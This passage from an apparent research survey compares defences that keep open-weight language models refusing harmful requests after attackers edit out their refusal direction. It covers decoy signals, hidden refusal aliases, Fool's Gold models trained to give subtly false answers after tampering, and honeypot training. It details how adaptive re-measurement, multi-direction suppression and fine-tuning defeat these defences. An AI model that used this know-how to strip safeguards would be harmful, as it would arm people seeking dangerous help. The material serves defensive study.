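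Disclosure mattered less when the attacker needed information that the object did not contain. Ceccato and colleagues gave their participants lectures on obfuscation beforehand, but renaming still slowed them down because knowing that names have been changed does not reveal the originals. Insomniac's protection depended more on surprise. Dodd calls novelty a great advantage for any protection, and he published his account only after crackers had broken the game. Trapdoors and Morphence's renewal schedule also lost some of their value once attackers took them into account.

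A single working crack was enough for everyone who wanted to copy a game, and a malware sample altered to evade a detector could usually evade it again. A publisher can't change discs already sold, but the operator of a classifier can replace the model and hope that old attacks stop working.

Disguised failure may make sharing a crack less useful when the protected object is a language model. Dodd reports that the crackers spent quite some time playing *Year of the Dragon* before they released the final crack, because earlier faulty ones had embarrassed them. A game has an end, so a few people can play it through and confirm for everyone else that the crack works. But people can ask a language model an unlimited range of questions, and a correct answer to one is little evidence that the next answer will be correct.

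## Experiment: decoy signals that misdirect attempts to remove refusal

An attacker who wants to edit refusal out of a model first has to find it. One common family of attacks measures how the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then suppresses that difference. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO), Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to spoil this measurement by adding a second, much larger difference to the model, so that the attacker suppresses the decoy and leaves refusal working. The trapdoors that Shan and colleagues built into image classifiers also drew attackers toward a planted target, but they needed a separate detector run by the operator, whereas DDO works entirely inside the released file.

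### A stronger false signal

The activations at any point in a model can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a model refuses questions about bread but answers questions about gardening. An attacker can estimate the "refusal direction" by drawing a line between the model's average positions for the two kinds of question. Suppressing movement along that line often stops the model from refusing.

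A two-dimensional example shows what a decoy can do. Suppose a late layer moves the activations by 1 unit along the refusal direction when a question is about bread. On the same questions, the defender makes an earlier layer add 10 units along a harmless direction at right angles to refusal. After both layers, the attacker measures a difference between bread questions and others of 1 unit along refusal and 10 along the decoy. This estimate's overlap with refusal is 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. If the attacker has already suppressed the decoy before the late layer adds its refusal signal, suppressing the mistaken estimate at that layer removes only about 1% of the signal.

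### Building the decoy

DDO starts with the same measurement an attacker would make. The developer runs 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the original model and estimates the refusal direction at each layer.

The developer then picks the neurons that will carry the decoy. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the activations and adds a fixed pattern to them in proportion to that number. DDO picks the neurons with the weakest output patterns, because overwriting them should disturb the model least. In the main test on Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer open-weight model from Meta, it used one neuron in each layer from 6 to 14.

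Each chosen neuron takes *a*, the position of the current activations along the refusal direction, and computes β*a*²σ(β*a*), where β is an adjustable gain and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It adds the result as a decoy signal along a direction at right angles to refusal. With β = 1.3, the value for Llama-3-8B, the result is about 11.5 when *a* is 3, about 1 when *a* is 1, and only 0.2 when *a* is −3. A request that moves the activations strongly toward refusal therefore produces a large decoy, while most harmless requests should produce little.

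The developer trains these decoy directions and leaves the original weights alone. Four losses guide the training:

- The refusal loss rewards the model for refusing harmful requests.
- The retention loss penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on harmless requests.
- The confusion loss simulates the attack on the current version and penalizes any change that the attack makes to the model's output.
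- The first-word loss favors openings such as "Sorry" over openings such as "Sure" on harmful requests. Without it, training can produce answers that start by agreeing and turn into a refusal in mid-sentence.

Finally, the developer writes the decoys into the weights, producing an ordinary model file that runs as fast as the original. A decoy can either replace a neuron's weights or be added to them. Replacement makes the decoy stronger but destroys the neuron's original function. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing between the two. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 42% of the time after replacement and 0% after addition, while on GLM-4-9B they succeeded 2% of the time after replacement and 48% after addition.

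The decoys also have to be in the right layers. Gemma-2-9B refused 93% of harmful requests before any attack. With decoys among the layers that produce refusal, it refused only 68%, but with decoys in earlier layers it still refused 93%.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attacker's estimate can overlap with refusal. If the attacker suppresses the *k* strongest directions in the measured difference, then

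overlap ≤ *R* / (*D*ₖ − *S*)

Here *D*ₖ is the strength of the *k*-th strongest decoy signal, *S* is the residual (everything in the measured difference that does not come from decoys), and *R* is the part of the residual along the refusal direction. The bound requires the decoy directions to be at right angles to the refusal direction and to each other, and *D*ₖ to be larger than *S*.

The decoys share a limited budget. If the squares of their strengths can add up to no more than *B*², the best protection against an attacker who suppresses *k* directions is *k* equal decoys, each of strength *B*/√*k*. With a refusal signal of 1, a residual of 2 and a budget of 12, the bound works out as follows:

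| Equal decoy directions | Strength of each | Bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 1/(3 − 2) = 1 |

The bound for sixteen decoys guarantees nothing, because overlap can never exceed 1. A single decoy has the best bound, but only against an attacker who suppresses one direction. If the attacker suppresses two, *D*₂ is zero and the theorem no longer applies. To guarantee an overlap of at most 0.5, a developer needs every decoy to have a strength of at least 4, and this budget is enough for nine such decoys.

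The decoys in real models differed greatly in strength. With one decoy neuron per layer, Muhamed and colleagues measured a strongest signal of 158.8 and a second strongest of 0.17. Adding more neurons did not help much on its own, because neurons that read the same refusal direction respond together. With four per layer, the two signals measured 339.0 and 2.33. When each of the four read a slightly different direction, the figures were 82.6 and 5.59, still a ratio of about 15 to 1. The paper does not report the residual alongside these strengths, so they cannot be used to calculate a numerical guarantee.

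A small overlap also doesn't ensure that refusal survives. In the two-dimensional example, suppose one layer always added refusal and decoy together in the ratio 1 to 10. The overlap would still be 0.1, but the combined signal would lie exactly along the attacker's estimate, so suppressing that direction would remove both. The theorem also covers only a single measurement, but an attacker can measure again after every edit. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this and use the bound only to help interpret repeated attacks.

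### Results on Llama-3-8B

Muhamed and colleagues tried three attacks that involve no training. The standard attack measures the difference once and suppresses it. The second uses an automated tool to search for effective edits to the weights, and they counted its most successful edit. The third is adaptive. It measures the difference again after each suppression, for up to eight rounds, and can stop at the best round.

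The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that judges counted as answered. Three automated judges scored the first two attacks, but only one scored the third, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others. The last three rows are defenses that fine-tune the whole model. RepBend reshapes how the model represents harmful requests, ReFAT trains it to refuse while its refusal direction is suppressed, and Circuit Breakers diverts its activations on harmful requests.

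| Defense | Standard attack | Automated tool | Adaptive attacker, best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8 | 18.0 | Not reported |
| DDO, eight varied decoys | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 |
| DDO, eight varied decoys, tuned separately | 0.6 | 19.3 | 75 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |

DDO nearly stopped the standard attack and did well against the tool, although RepBend did much better against the tool. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning spreads refusal across many weights, which makes it harder to work around than a handful of edited neurons.

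The adaptive attacker largely defeated every defense. Against DDO with eight varied decoys, its success rate was 0% after one round, 28% after three and 65% after five. The separately tuned version did worse than no defense by this measure. An attacker who notices that the model still refuses can measure again, and five rounds take roughly ten minutes. The abstract of an earlier conference version, also titled *Decoy Direction Optimization*, describes DDO as "matching" trained defenses at 65% against 58%, while the September paper uses the more cautious "comparable".

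The attack reduced the model's quality more when DDO was used. On a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the undefended model fell from 7.89 to 7.47 when the attack reached 73% success. The model with eight varied decoys fell from 7.67 to 6.17 at 65% success. The separately tuned version scored 2.95 at its worst round, so an attacker would probably prefer the round before, which had 66% success and a score of 5.27. RepBend scored 6.62 at its worst round. In these results, the attacker ends up with a somewhat worse model that answers most harmful requests.

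### Why random and linear decoys failed

Planting a signal at right angles to refusal is not enough. When Muhamed and colleagues used random decoy directions without training them, the standard attack on Llama-3-8B still succeeded 72.3% of the time. They also removed one part of the full method at a time:

| Version of DDO | Success of the standard attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.8 |
| Random choice of neurons | 15.3 |
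| Decoys added to the old weights | 16.5 |
| No retention loss | 22.4 |
| No first-word loss | 41.8 |
| No confusion loss | 43.2 |

The confusion loss is important, as expected, because it trains the decoys to survive an attack. The first-word loss matters nearly as much, because a model that has opened with "Sure" may go on to comply.

They also tried fourteen other edits. Three of them moved or mixed the refusal signal by linear operations, which change all activations in fixed proportions. Attack success was 92% when the edit added decoys in proportion to refusal, 68% when it rotated the refusal direction, and 86% when it rerouted harmful activations toward random targets, compared with 80% for the undefended model in a matching test. After a linear change, a direction still separates harmful from harmless requests, and an attacker who measures the defended model finds it. DDO's gate is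 nonlinear because doubling *a* roughly quadruples the decoy, so refusal and decoy do not keep a fixed ratio.

Some cruder edits lowered attack success by making the model worse at conversation. Rescaling the model's preference for certain words reduced attack success to 0.7%, but the model then scored only 1.72 on the conversation test.

### Other models and the cost of tuning

DDO kept the standard attack below 10% on all six main model families. The comparison with RepBend shows how much a trained defense can vary from one model to another:

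| Model | No defense | RepBend | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 24.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

RepBend's 0% on Yi is less impressive because that model answered 44.3% of harmful requests even without an attack. DDO's figure on Yi was 5%. Seven more models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, also stayed below 10% with DDO. But Muhamed and colleagues ran the automated tool and the adaptive attack only on Llama-3-8B, so the results for the other models cover only the weakest of the three attacks.

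Another caution about the Mistral result is that many of the defended model's replies to harmful requests may have been neither clear refusals nor useful answers. In a separate check without any attack, standard refusal phrases appeared in 58% of the original model's replies to harmful requests, but in only 18% with DDO. Yet the judges counted just 5.7% of direct harmful requests as answered with DDO, down from 40.6%. The comparison is imperfect because a phrase search misses refusals in unusual wording and the two tests differ in other ways.

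One DDO run takes about two minutes on a single A100, a common data-center processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses. The claim that DDO is 30 to 450 times faster per configuration comes from this comparison. But choosing the settings took 30 runs for each of the main models, or about an hour, not counting evaluation. The trained defenses were tried in only three to five configurations per model outside Llama-3, so DDO had more chances to find good settings. Counting three of those configurations at 1 to 15 hours each, DDO's advantage is closer to 3 to 45 times, which is still substantial for a developer who releases models often.

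### Attackers who know about the decoys

The tests follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the attacker knows the developer used DDO. The attacker might then look for the edited neurons and disable them before trying the standard attack. Muhamed and colleagues tested three ways of identifying suspicious neurons, and gave the attacker a head start by searching only the layers that contained decoys. Attack success reached at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The decoys make the edited neurons harder to find because they corrupt the estimate of the refusal direction that the attacker uses in the search.

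An attacker could still find the neurons. Muhamed and colleagues note that their default way of writing the decoys leaves a statistical trace that a detector could flag. They describe how to disguise the trace, but didn't do so in any of the models they tested.

Collecting more examples did not help the attacker either. The attack's success rate stayed between 6% and 12%, with no steady rise, when using between 32 and 1,024 requests of each kind. More examples reduce random error in the estimate, but they don't correct for the decoy, because it shifts the average itself.

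Suppressing several directions at once may work better, though the evidence conflicts. The paper's main text includes results for this attack from two experiments with different setups. In one, which used a single decoy per layer, the attack succeeded 4% of the time when the attacker suppressed one direction, 16% with two, 39% with sixteen and 79% with thirty-two. The success rate against the undefended model was 80%.

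The other experiment varied the number of decoys per layer:

| Directions suppressed | One decoy | Two decoys | Four decoys | Eight decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Muhamed and colleagues take this as confirmation that extra decoys weaken protection against one direction and strengthen it against many, but the evidence is thin. At sixteen directions, extra decoys reduced the attacker's success only from 5% to 2%. Against a single direction, eight decoys protected better than four, contrary to the claim. With one decoy, suppressing a second direction cut the attacker's success from 10% to 1%, although under the theory one decoy gives no protection in that case. The first experiment, which tested up to thirty-two directions compared with sixteen in the second, fits the theory better and gives developers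 more reason for concern.

### Hiding the signal instead

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tries to make refusal harder to measure without planting a larger signal. It replaces the activations that carry refusal with small random substitutes, then adjusts later layers to work with those substitutes. On a scale where higher scores mean more refusal, the attack lowered the undefended Llama-3-8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7 and the defended model's from 10.2 to 7.8. The gain was larger on Gemma-2-9B, where the defense raised the score after the attack from −16.0 to −1.3, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 56.2% to 33.6%.

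*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defense that uses pairs of neighboring layers. The first layer distorts the refusal signal where attackers usually measure it, and the second repairs the activations before the model continues processing. The researchers tested the defense on four models with an automated tool for removing refusal, counting only edits that changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts by less than a set amount. The defense raised the lowest refusal rate the tool could reach from an average of 16.25% to 71.75%. Under a stricter limit on side effects, however, one of the four models refused fewer harmful requests with the defense (78%) than without it (97%). The researchers did not test the defense against attackers who estimate the refusal direction in other ways.

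Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (*INSEP*, 2026) fine-tuned models so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would measure, while the models still refuse the harmful ones. They compared this method with six earlier defenses on eight models, using five attacks. DDO appeared too late to be included. They scored each defense by multiplying its resistance to attack by measures of how well the model still worked. INSEP averaged 0.80 out of 1, and the next best defense averaged 0.56. These are the designers' own results, and most of the attacks used prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts.

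Their comparison also shows that attack success rates can mislead when used alone. Truong's method looked excellent on Qwen2.5-7B when only harmful answers were counted, but just 54% of the model's replies were coherent. Circuit Breakers, which worked well on Llama-3-8B in the DDO paper, gave almost no protection on the same Qwen model. No independent group has yet tested DDO in a comparison of this kind.

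### Fine-tuning and clean twins

Muhamed and colleagues exclude two kinds of attacker. The first fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning does not need an estimate of the refusal direction, so it is not obvious how a decoy that corrupts the estimate would stop it. In Proud and Fram's experiment, hardening against direct edits did not stop fine-tuning. *Bait-and-Recover* and INSEP leave out this attack too. Muhamed and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that most people who remove safeguards use ready-made editing tools, which need less skill. That is reasonable for casual misuse, but a determined attacker can fine-tune the model instead.

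The other is an attacker who has a clean twin, meaning a public copy of the same model without the defense. Truong therefore offers his method only for first releases, as Russinovich does.

DDO is inexpensive to apply, and Muhamed and colleagues propose that hosting platforms and other distributors could use it on models before passing them on. But when the original is already public, a defended copy protects only against people who don't look for the original. All thirteen models they tested were already public. Even for a first release, the developer would have to keep any unprotected earlier checkpoint private.

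Once an attack removes refusal, DDO no longer affects what the model tells the attacker, whereas Russinovich trains models to give false answers in that case.

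## Experiment: models trained to fail with false or useless answers

Russinovich designed Fool's Gold, published in August 2026, on the assumption that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The defense trains a model to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to give confident and often wrong answers after someone edits the refusal out. SDD, one of the self-destructing models, also gives bad answers to harmful requests, but they are on unrelated subjects, which an attacker would notice at once.

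Some of the answers can be right, as long as the attacker has to check each one. Checking can take a great deal of time and money for the chemical and biological hazards that Fool's Gold covers, and Russinovich argues that an unreliable source loses its value when checking is this demanding.

### Writing the false answers

Suppose a developer wants to protect a bread recipe. The real recipe dissolves dried yeast in water at 35°C, mixes it with flour and salt, leaves the dough to double in size and bakes it at 230°C. A decoy changes only the water temperature, to 85°C, which kills the yeast. The loaf comes out flat, and a beginner would not know which step caused this.

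Each decoy in Fool's Gold changes one critical element, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps, and is meant to keep everything else the same, including the length and tone of the original. It contains no warnings or hints. Decoys for the same request are meant to use the same false value, so an attacker who compares several answers may find that they agree.

To build a set of decoys, Russinovich collected harmful requests from public safety tests and kept only those that the original model refused every time. He then removed refusal from a private copy of the model, recorded its answers and discarded those that an automated judge did not rate as capable. This copy also wrote the decoys, so their wording stayed close to the model's own. A checking program sent decoys back for rewriting until the chosen element was wrong enough to ruin the procedure and the other elements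 were intact. The resulting set was small, with 260 decoys shared by the three Qwen3.5 models.

### Training under a simulated attack

The model should give false answers only after an attacker removes its safeguards, so the training program switches between two states of the same model. In the attacked state, it suppresses the model's refusal direction, as an attacker would, and trains the model to give the false answers. In the ordinary state, it trains the model to behave as it did before. Both kinds of training adjust the same weights, and the program re-estimates the refusal direction every 100 steps because the model keeps changing.

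The first stage minimizes the sum

*L* = *L*(decoy) + *L*(refusal) + 2 × *L*(drift)

*L*(decoy) is low when the attacked model gives high probability to the decoy's words. *L*(refusal) is low when the ordinary model gives high probability to the original model's refusals. *L*(drift) measures how far the ordinary model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original's, and the factor of 2 doubles its weight.

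After 300 steps, *L*(decoy) had fallen to about 0.02. A word that the model gives probability *p* adds −ln *p* to the loss, so 0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for each word. The attacked model had almost memorized its training decoys. But many of the answers it wrote itself were still usable, because it had kept its knowledge of the subject and could express it in new words. Only about 20% to 40% were fatally flawed.

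The second stage works on those new answers. The program attacks the current model, collects 16 answers to each training request and has a judge sort them. It then pairs a fatally flawed answer with a usable one and trains the attacked model to favor the flawed one, using a method known as direct preference optimization. Let *g*(flawed) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the flawed answer compared with a fixed reference copy, and *g*(usable) the same amount for the usable answer. The loss for the pair is

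−ln σ(0.1 × [*g*(flawed) − *g*(usable)])

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, as in DDO. Before any training, both amounts are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. It falls as the flawed answer gains on the usable one. The refusal and drift terms stay in force throughout.

The developer repeats this for up to eight rounds, each time with the usable answers that remain. Training stops early if the share of flawed answers no longer improves, if too few usable answers are left, or if the ordinary model becomes noticeably less helpful on harmless requests. An early version taught the model to favor decoys with recognizable wording, so Russinovich added a filter to exclude those decoys.

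Both stages were necessary. When he skipped the first and went straight to preference training, only 4.7% of answers were fatally flawed, compared with about 3% for an undefended model in the same test. After both stages, including four rounds of the second, Qwen3-14B was tested on 74 requests it had not seen in training, with four answers to each. All four answers were flawed for 54 of the requests, and none were flawed for three.

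### The marker experiment

Russinovich ran a separate experiment with a harmless marker to test whether the simulated attack caused this behavior. He trained Qwen3-14B to open its replies to certain prompts with the word "ABLITERATED!", a reference to abliteration, the common name for suppressing a refusal direction. One version learned the marker under the simulated attack and the other learned it without the attack, with the same penalties on refusal and drift. He trained each version three times with different random seeds, then attacked every model with a refusal direction he had derived independently.

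| How the model learned the marker | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Under simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary training | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The figures are the average probability that a reply opened with the marker, over 101 prompts that were not in the training set.

The second row shows the result for ordinary training, the simpler method. It clearly taught the model the marker, but the attack almost erased it, probably because the model had come to rely on activations that the attack suppresses. A developer who taught a model false answers this way might lose them along with refusal.

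In an earlier version of the experiment, a model trained under simulated attack without either penalty gave the marker on all 64 training prompts before anyone had attacked it. Adding either the refusal penalty or the drift penalty reduced this to zero. Training under simulated attack makes the behavior survive safety removal, and the penalties keep it from appearing before then.

The experiment shows that training can tie a behavior to the attacked state, but it covered only one model, and a fixed word is much easier to learn than a plausible error in a procedure. The main results address whether training can tie false answers to that state as reliably.

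### Results on eight models

Russinovich applied the method to eight models from five families. He derived a fresh attack from each defended model and accepted it only if the attacked model refused no more than 20% of a set of harmful requests and still wrote coherent answers that actually complied. This kept him from crediting the defense for an attack that had simply failed.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked between three and seven critical elements in each answer. It recorded a fatal flaw if the weakest element would make the procedure fail when followed as written, without a layperson knowing why. To pass, a defended model needed a fatal-flaw rate of at least 40% after the attack. Before the attack, it also had to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests and stay within limits on how much helpfulness and mathematical ability it lost.

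| Model | Undefended, after attack (%) | Defended, after attack (%) | Gain (points) | Defended, separate prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 37.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 92.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 | 27.4 | 63.2 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 83.9 | 78.7 |
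| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 | 41.2 | 52.3 |

Seven of the eight passed. Their fatal-flaw rates ranged from 51% to 90%, which was 27 to 84 percentage points above the rates for undefended models after the same kind of attack.

Only Qwen3.5-9B failed. Its defended version reached half the required rate, and its gain of 6.6 points could plausibly be as small as 0.8. The two larger Qwen3.5 models did better, but they also differed in how much training they received and in the attack used on them, so the comparison does not show that the method needs a large model. Qwen3-14B, the second smallest of the eight models by total parameters, had the highest rate.

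The pass mark is also of little use for judging gpt-oss-20b, because the undefended version already exceeded 40%. The gain is more informative, and it shrank on other requests. The first three columns of figures come from requests that were kept out of the training set but that Russinovich used repeatedly to choose which version of each model to keep. On 100 requests not previously used in the project, the gain for gpt-oss-20b was 13.5 points, about half the original gain. The gain for gemma-4-31B was 75.5 points. The other models' fatal-flaw rates stayed within five points of the original figures.

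The behavior extended beyond the requests in the training set. After the attack, 84% of Qwen3-14B's answers to reworded training requests were fatally flawed. Under five variations of the attack, the rate stayed between 91% and 96%. On 200 requests about harms outside the chemical and biological training set, the rate was 41%, compared with 8% for the undefended model. The rate changed little for persuasive writing, because it has no procedure to get wrong.

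Attackers can avoid the false answers by leaving the weights alone. When Russinovich used prompts designed to get past refusal on the defended Qwen3-14B without editing its weights, the model refused only 1.7% of the time, and 18.6% of its answers were fatally flawed, compared with 20% for the original, undefended model. The defense is designed to stay inactive when the weights are unedited, because decoys would otherwise change what every user receives. He leaves such prompts to other safeguards. This is a large gap for an open-weight model, because no operator can notice or limit the attempts.

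### Checking the judge

Nearly all of these figures depend on one automated judge. To test it, an expert in chemical and biological hazards graded 140 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The expert could not reach a verdict on 39. Of the other 101, the judge had marked 49 as fatally flawed, and the expert agreed on 42 of them (85.7%). But the expert also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers that the judge had passed.

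The second error reduces the apparent benefit of the defense, because it means that undefended models were wrong more often than the judge reported. If the judge calls a share *q* of answers fatally flawed, and both of the expert's rates hold everywhere, the corrected share is

0.857*q* + 0.404(1 − *q*) = 0.404 + 0.453*q*

Any difference between two models therefore shrinks to about 45% of its original size. For Qwen3-14B, the defended rate falls from 89.9% to about 81% and the undefended rate rises from 18.6% to about 49%, so the gain drops from 71 points to 32. Russinovich reports that recalibration cuts the gains roughly in half, though they remain positive for every passing model in the audit.

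Even this may overstate the defence's effect, because the formula assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both kinds of model. The judge had missed fatal flaws in 17 of the 22 undefended answers where the expert found them, but in only 6 of the 39 defended ones. When the expert compared paired answers from Qwen3-14B, only the defended answer had a fatal flaw in 22 pairs, and only the undefended answer had one in 6. That difference was statistically significant, but not when the analysis included only first-seen cases.

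A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, confirmed 78 of 85 fatal verdicts and was stricter overall. Judges from Anthropic's Claude family declined to grade so many answers that their results did not meet the study's standard. The evidence supports a real effect, at least on Qwen3-14B, but its size is uncertain. Other researchers cannot settle this by repeating the study exactly, because Russinovich has withheld the decoys and the defended models for safety reasons.

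### Ranking useless answers above usable ones

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the attacks that Fool's Gold leaves out, in which someone gets past a model's refusals by changing the input. Many of these attacks are automated. A program tries one prompt after another, and a second model judges whether each reply is harmful. The researchers wanted the program to stop at a reply that the second model rates as harmful but that is useless to a person.

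Simko and colleagues call such replies honeypots. A honeypot for a bread recipe might open with a cheerful promise to help, then give six confident steps that include kneading the oven and leaving the salt to rise. To write honeypots for real harmful requests, they used an open-weight model that someone had already modified to stop refusing, and told it to write answers that looked dangerous but would read as a joke to a human.

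Refusal remains the best outcome. The training penalizes both honeypots and usable harmful answers, but ranks the honeypot as the lesser failure. Let *s* be the average log-probability that the model gives to each word of an answer. The ranking part of the loss, with the default settings, is

−ln σ(2 × [*s*(honeypot) − *s*(harmful) − 0.5])

Suppose the model starts with *s* = −2 for the honeypot and −1.5 for the harmful answer. The bracket equals −1 and the loss is about 2.13. If training lowers the two scores to −5 and −6.5, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is about 0.13. Both answers are now much less likely, and the honeypot is more likely than the harmful answer.

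Unlike the formula in Fool's Gold, this one doesn't use a copy of the original model as a reference. The original model gives honeypots a very low probability because they contain so much nonsense. Measured against that starting point, a honeypot could become much more likely and still be less likely than the harmful answer.

Most of the five automated judges could barely tell the two kinds of answer apart. The table gives the share of each training set that each judge flagged.

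| Judge | Harmful answers flagged (%) | Honeypots flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.2 | 90.6 |
| JailJudge | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.9 | 84.3 |
| WildGuard | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, told to look for usable help | 78.2 | 36.1 |

People were harder to fool. Six AI safety researchers rated how usable the answers were from 0 to 4, giving harmful answers an average of 3.38 and honeypots 1.50. Their average ratings for whether the answers made sense were 3.65 and 1.48. A person who reads a typical honeypot will probably see that something is wrong with it. Fool's Gold is designed to produce errors that a layperson would miss, so the two methods are useful against different attackers. Honeypots mainly create more work for someone running attacks on a large scale, who needs a better judge or a human reader.

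Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two existing defenses, Circuit Breakers and a simple method that makes harmful answers less likely. They tested each on two models with two attacks. The first attack adjusts the numerical form of the prompt, which requires a copy of the model. The second uses another language model that learns from a judge's scores to write better prompts. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four judges.

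| Model and defense | Attack on numerical input: without, with honeypots (%) | Learned prompts: without, with honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, simple method | 51.6, 30.6 | 78.6, 59.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers | 51.8, 46.5 | 47.4, 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple method | 33.1, 25.9 | 74.0, 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Circuit Breakers | 45.8, 32.6 | 72.8, 55.1 |

Honeypots helped in seven of the eight settings and lowered the attack success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. In the eighth, Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers became more vulnerable to learned prompts. The researchers had chosen the strength of the honeypot training by testing against the attack on numerical input. They suggest that the strongest training, which performed best in that test, was a poor choice against learned prompts.

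The attacks that succeeded also produced less useful answers. When people rated Qwen3-8B's replies to learned prompts, honeypots reduced average usefulness from 2.43 to 1.71 with the simple method and from 1.95 to 0.84 with Circuit Breakers. The second drop overstates how much worse the actual answers became, because part of it came from refusals, which rose from 25% to 57% of replies.

In a further test on Llama-3-8B, the most realistic honeypots worked better than the most obviously useless ones. After training with the most obviously useless honeypots, GPT-OSS-Safeguard classified every reply that HarmBench flagged as still usable. With the most realistic ones, the share fell to 47%. Honeypots may need to resemble harmful answers closely enough to compete with them. Qwen3-8B showed no clear pattern.

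All these attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are poor evidence about safety removal. In the closest test, attackers used a large set of usable harmful answers to train a short prefix, a few numerical inputs placed before every request. Adding honeypots raised the attack's average success rate in three of four settings, including from 77% to 92% for Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers. The exception was Qwen3-8B with Circuit Breakers, where the rate fell from 77% to 53%. Simko and colleagues conclude that honeypots may need additional training against tampering. An attacker who can download a model can also train it on harmful data, so current honeypots do not dependably protect open-weight models.

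### False documents in the training data

A developer could plant falsehoods earlier, by teaching the model a false version of a subject before it learns the true one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this as an addition to filtering. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, and the researchers expected false information to make them even more resistant.

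The researchers had another language model rewrite about 24,000 biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, such as wrong numbers and invented names. The other replaced the specialist content with muddled school-level biology. They then mixed the false papers into the data for the last phase of pre-training.

On multiple-choice tests, the models seemed slightly slower to learn the missing subject during fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. On other tests, the false papers raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary helped the models guess the right option. They also think that altering each paper separately gave the models no consistent false account to learn, because two papers on the same topic could contradict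 each other.

They tried something closer to Fool's Gold on two small models with 1.7 billion parameters, training them to answer harmful requests plausibly but incompetently. This was largely ineffective against the attacks they tested, which included fine-tuning and several kinds of prompt. The training did not simulate an attack, and the marker experiment gives some reason to think this matters. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the models were small and the attacks differed from the one in Fool's Gold.

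Training on false documents can work in other circumstances. Anthropic's alignment team had earlier reported success on a small scale, so the failure surprised O'Brien and colleagues. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later found that the technique often, but not always, implants lasting beliefs, and that implausible ones are brittle. This brittleness is a problem for a developer who wants to teach a model a false version of a whole field, because a model that has learned ordinary chemistry and biology will know many facts that the false version contradicts. Fool's Gold avoids the problem by leaving the model's knowledge intact and training it to give wrong answers only in the attacked state.

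### Apparent success and correctness

According to Russinovich, nearly 100% of attacks on models defended with Fool's Gold succeed by the usual measure, a classifier that looks for compliance. This is expected, because the defense is meant to let the model answer.

More detailed scoring doesn't solve the problem if it rewards answers for sounding specific and convincing. StrongREJECT, the judge that also appears in the honeypot study, scores answers from 0 to 1 roughly on those qualities. The table compares its scores with the share of answers rated 0.5 or higher that had fatal flaws. The test used 50 requests with two answers each.

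| Model, after attack | Average score: undefended, defended | Fatal flaws in well-rated answers: undefended, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79, 0.74 | 38, 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78, 0.89 | 18, 57 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.98, 0.80 | 2, 87 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.89, 0.72 | 57, 76 |

An attacker who relied on the scores would see little wrong with the defended Qwen3-14B and would prefer the defended version of Qwen3.5-27B to the undefended one. Another test, FORTRESS, checks an answer against an expert's list of what it should contain. Russinovich tested 24 versions of top-scoring answers into which a program had inserted errors, and none lost any credit.

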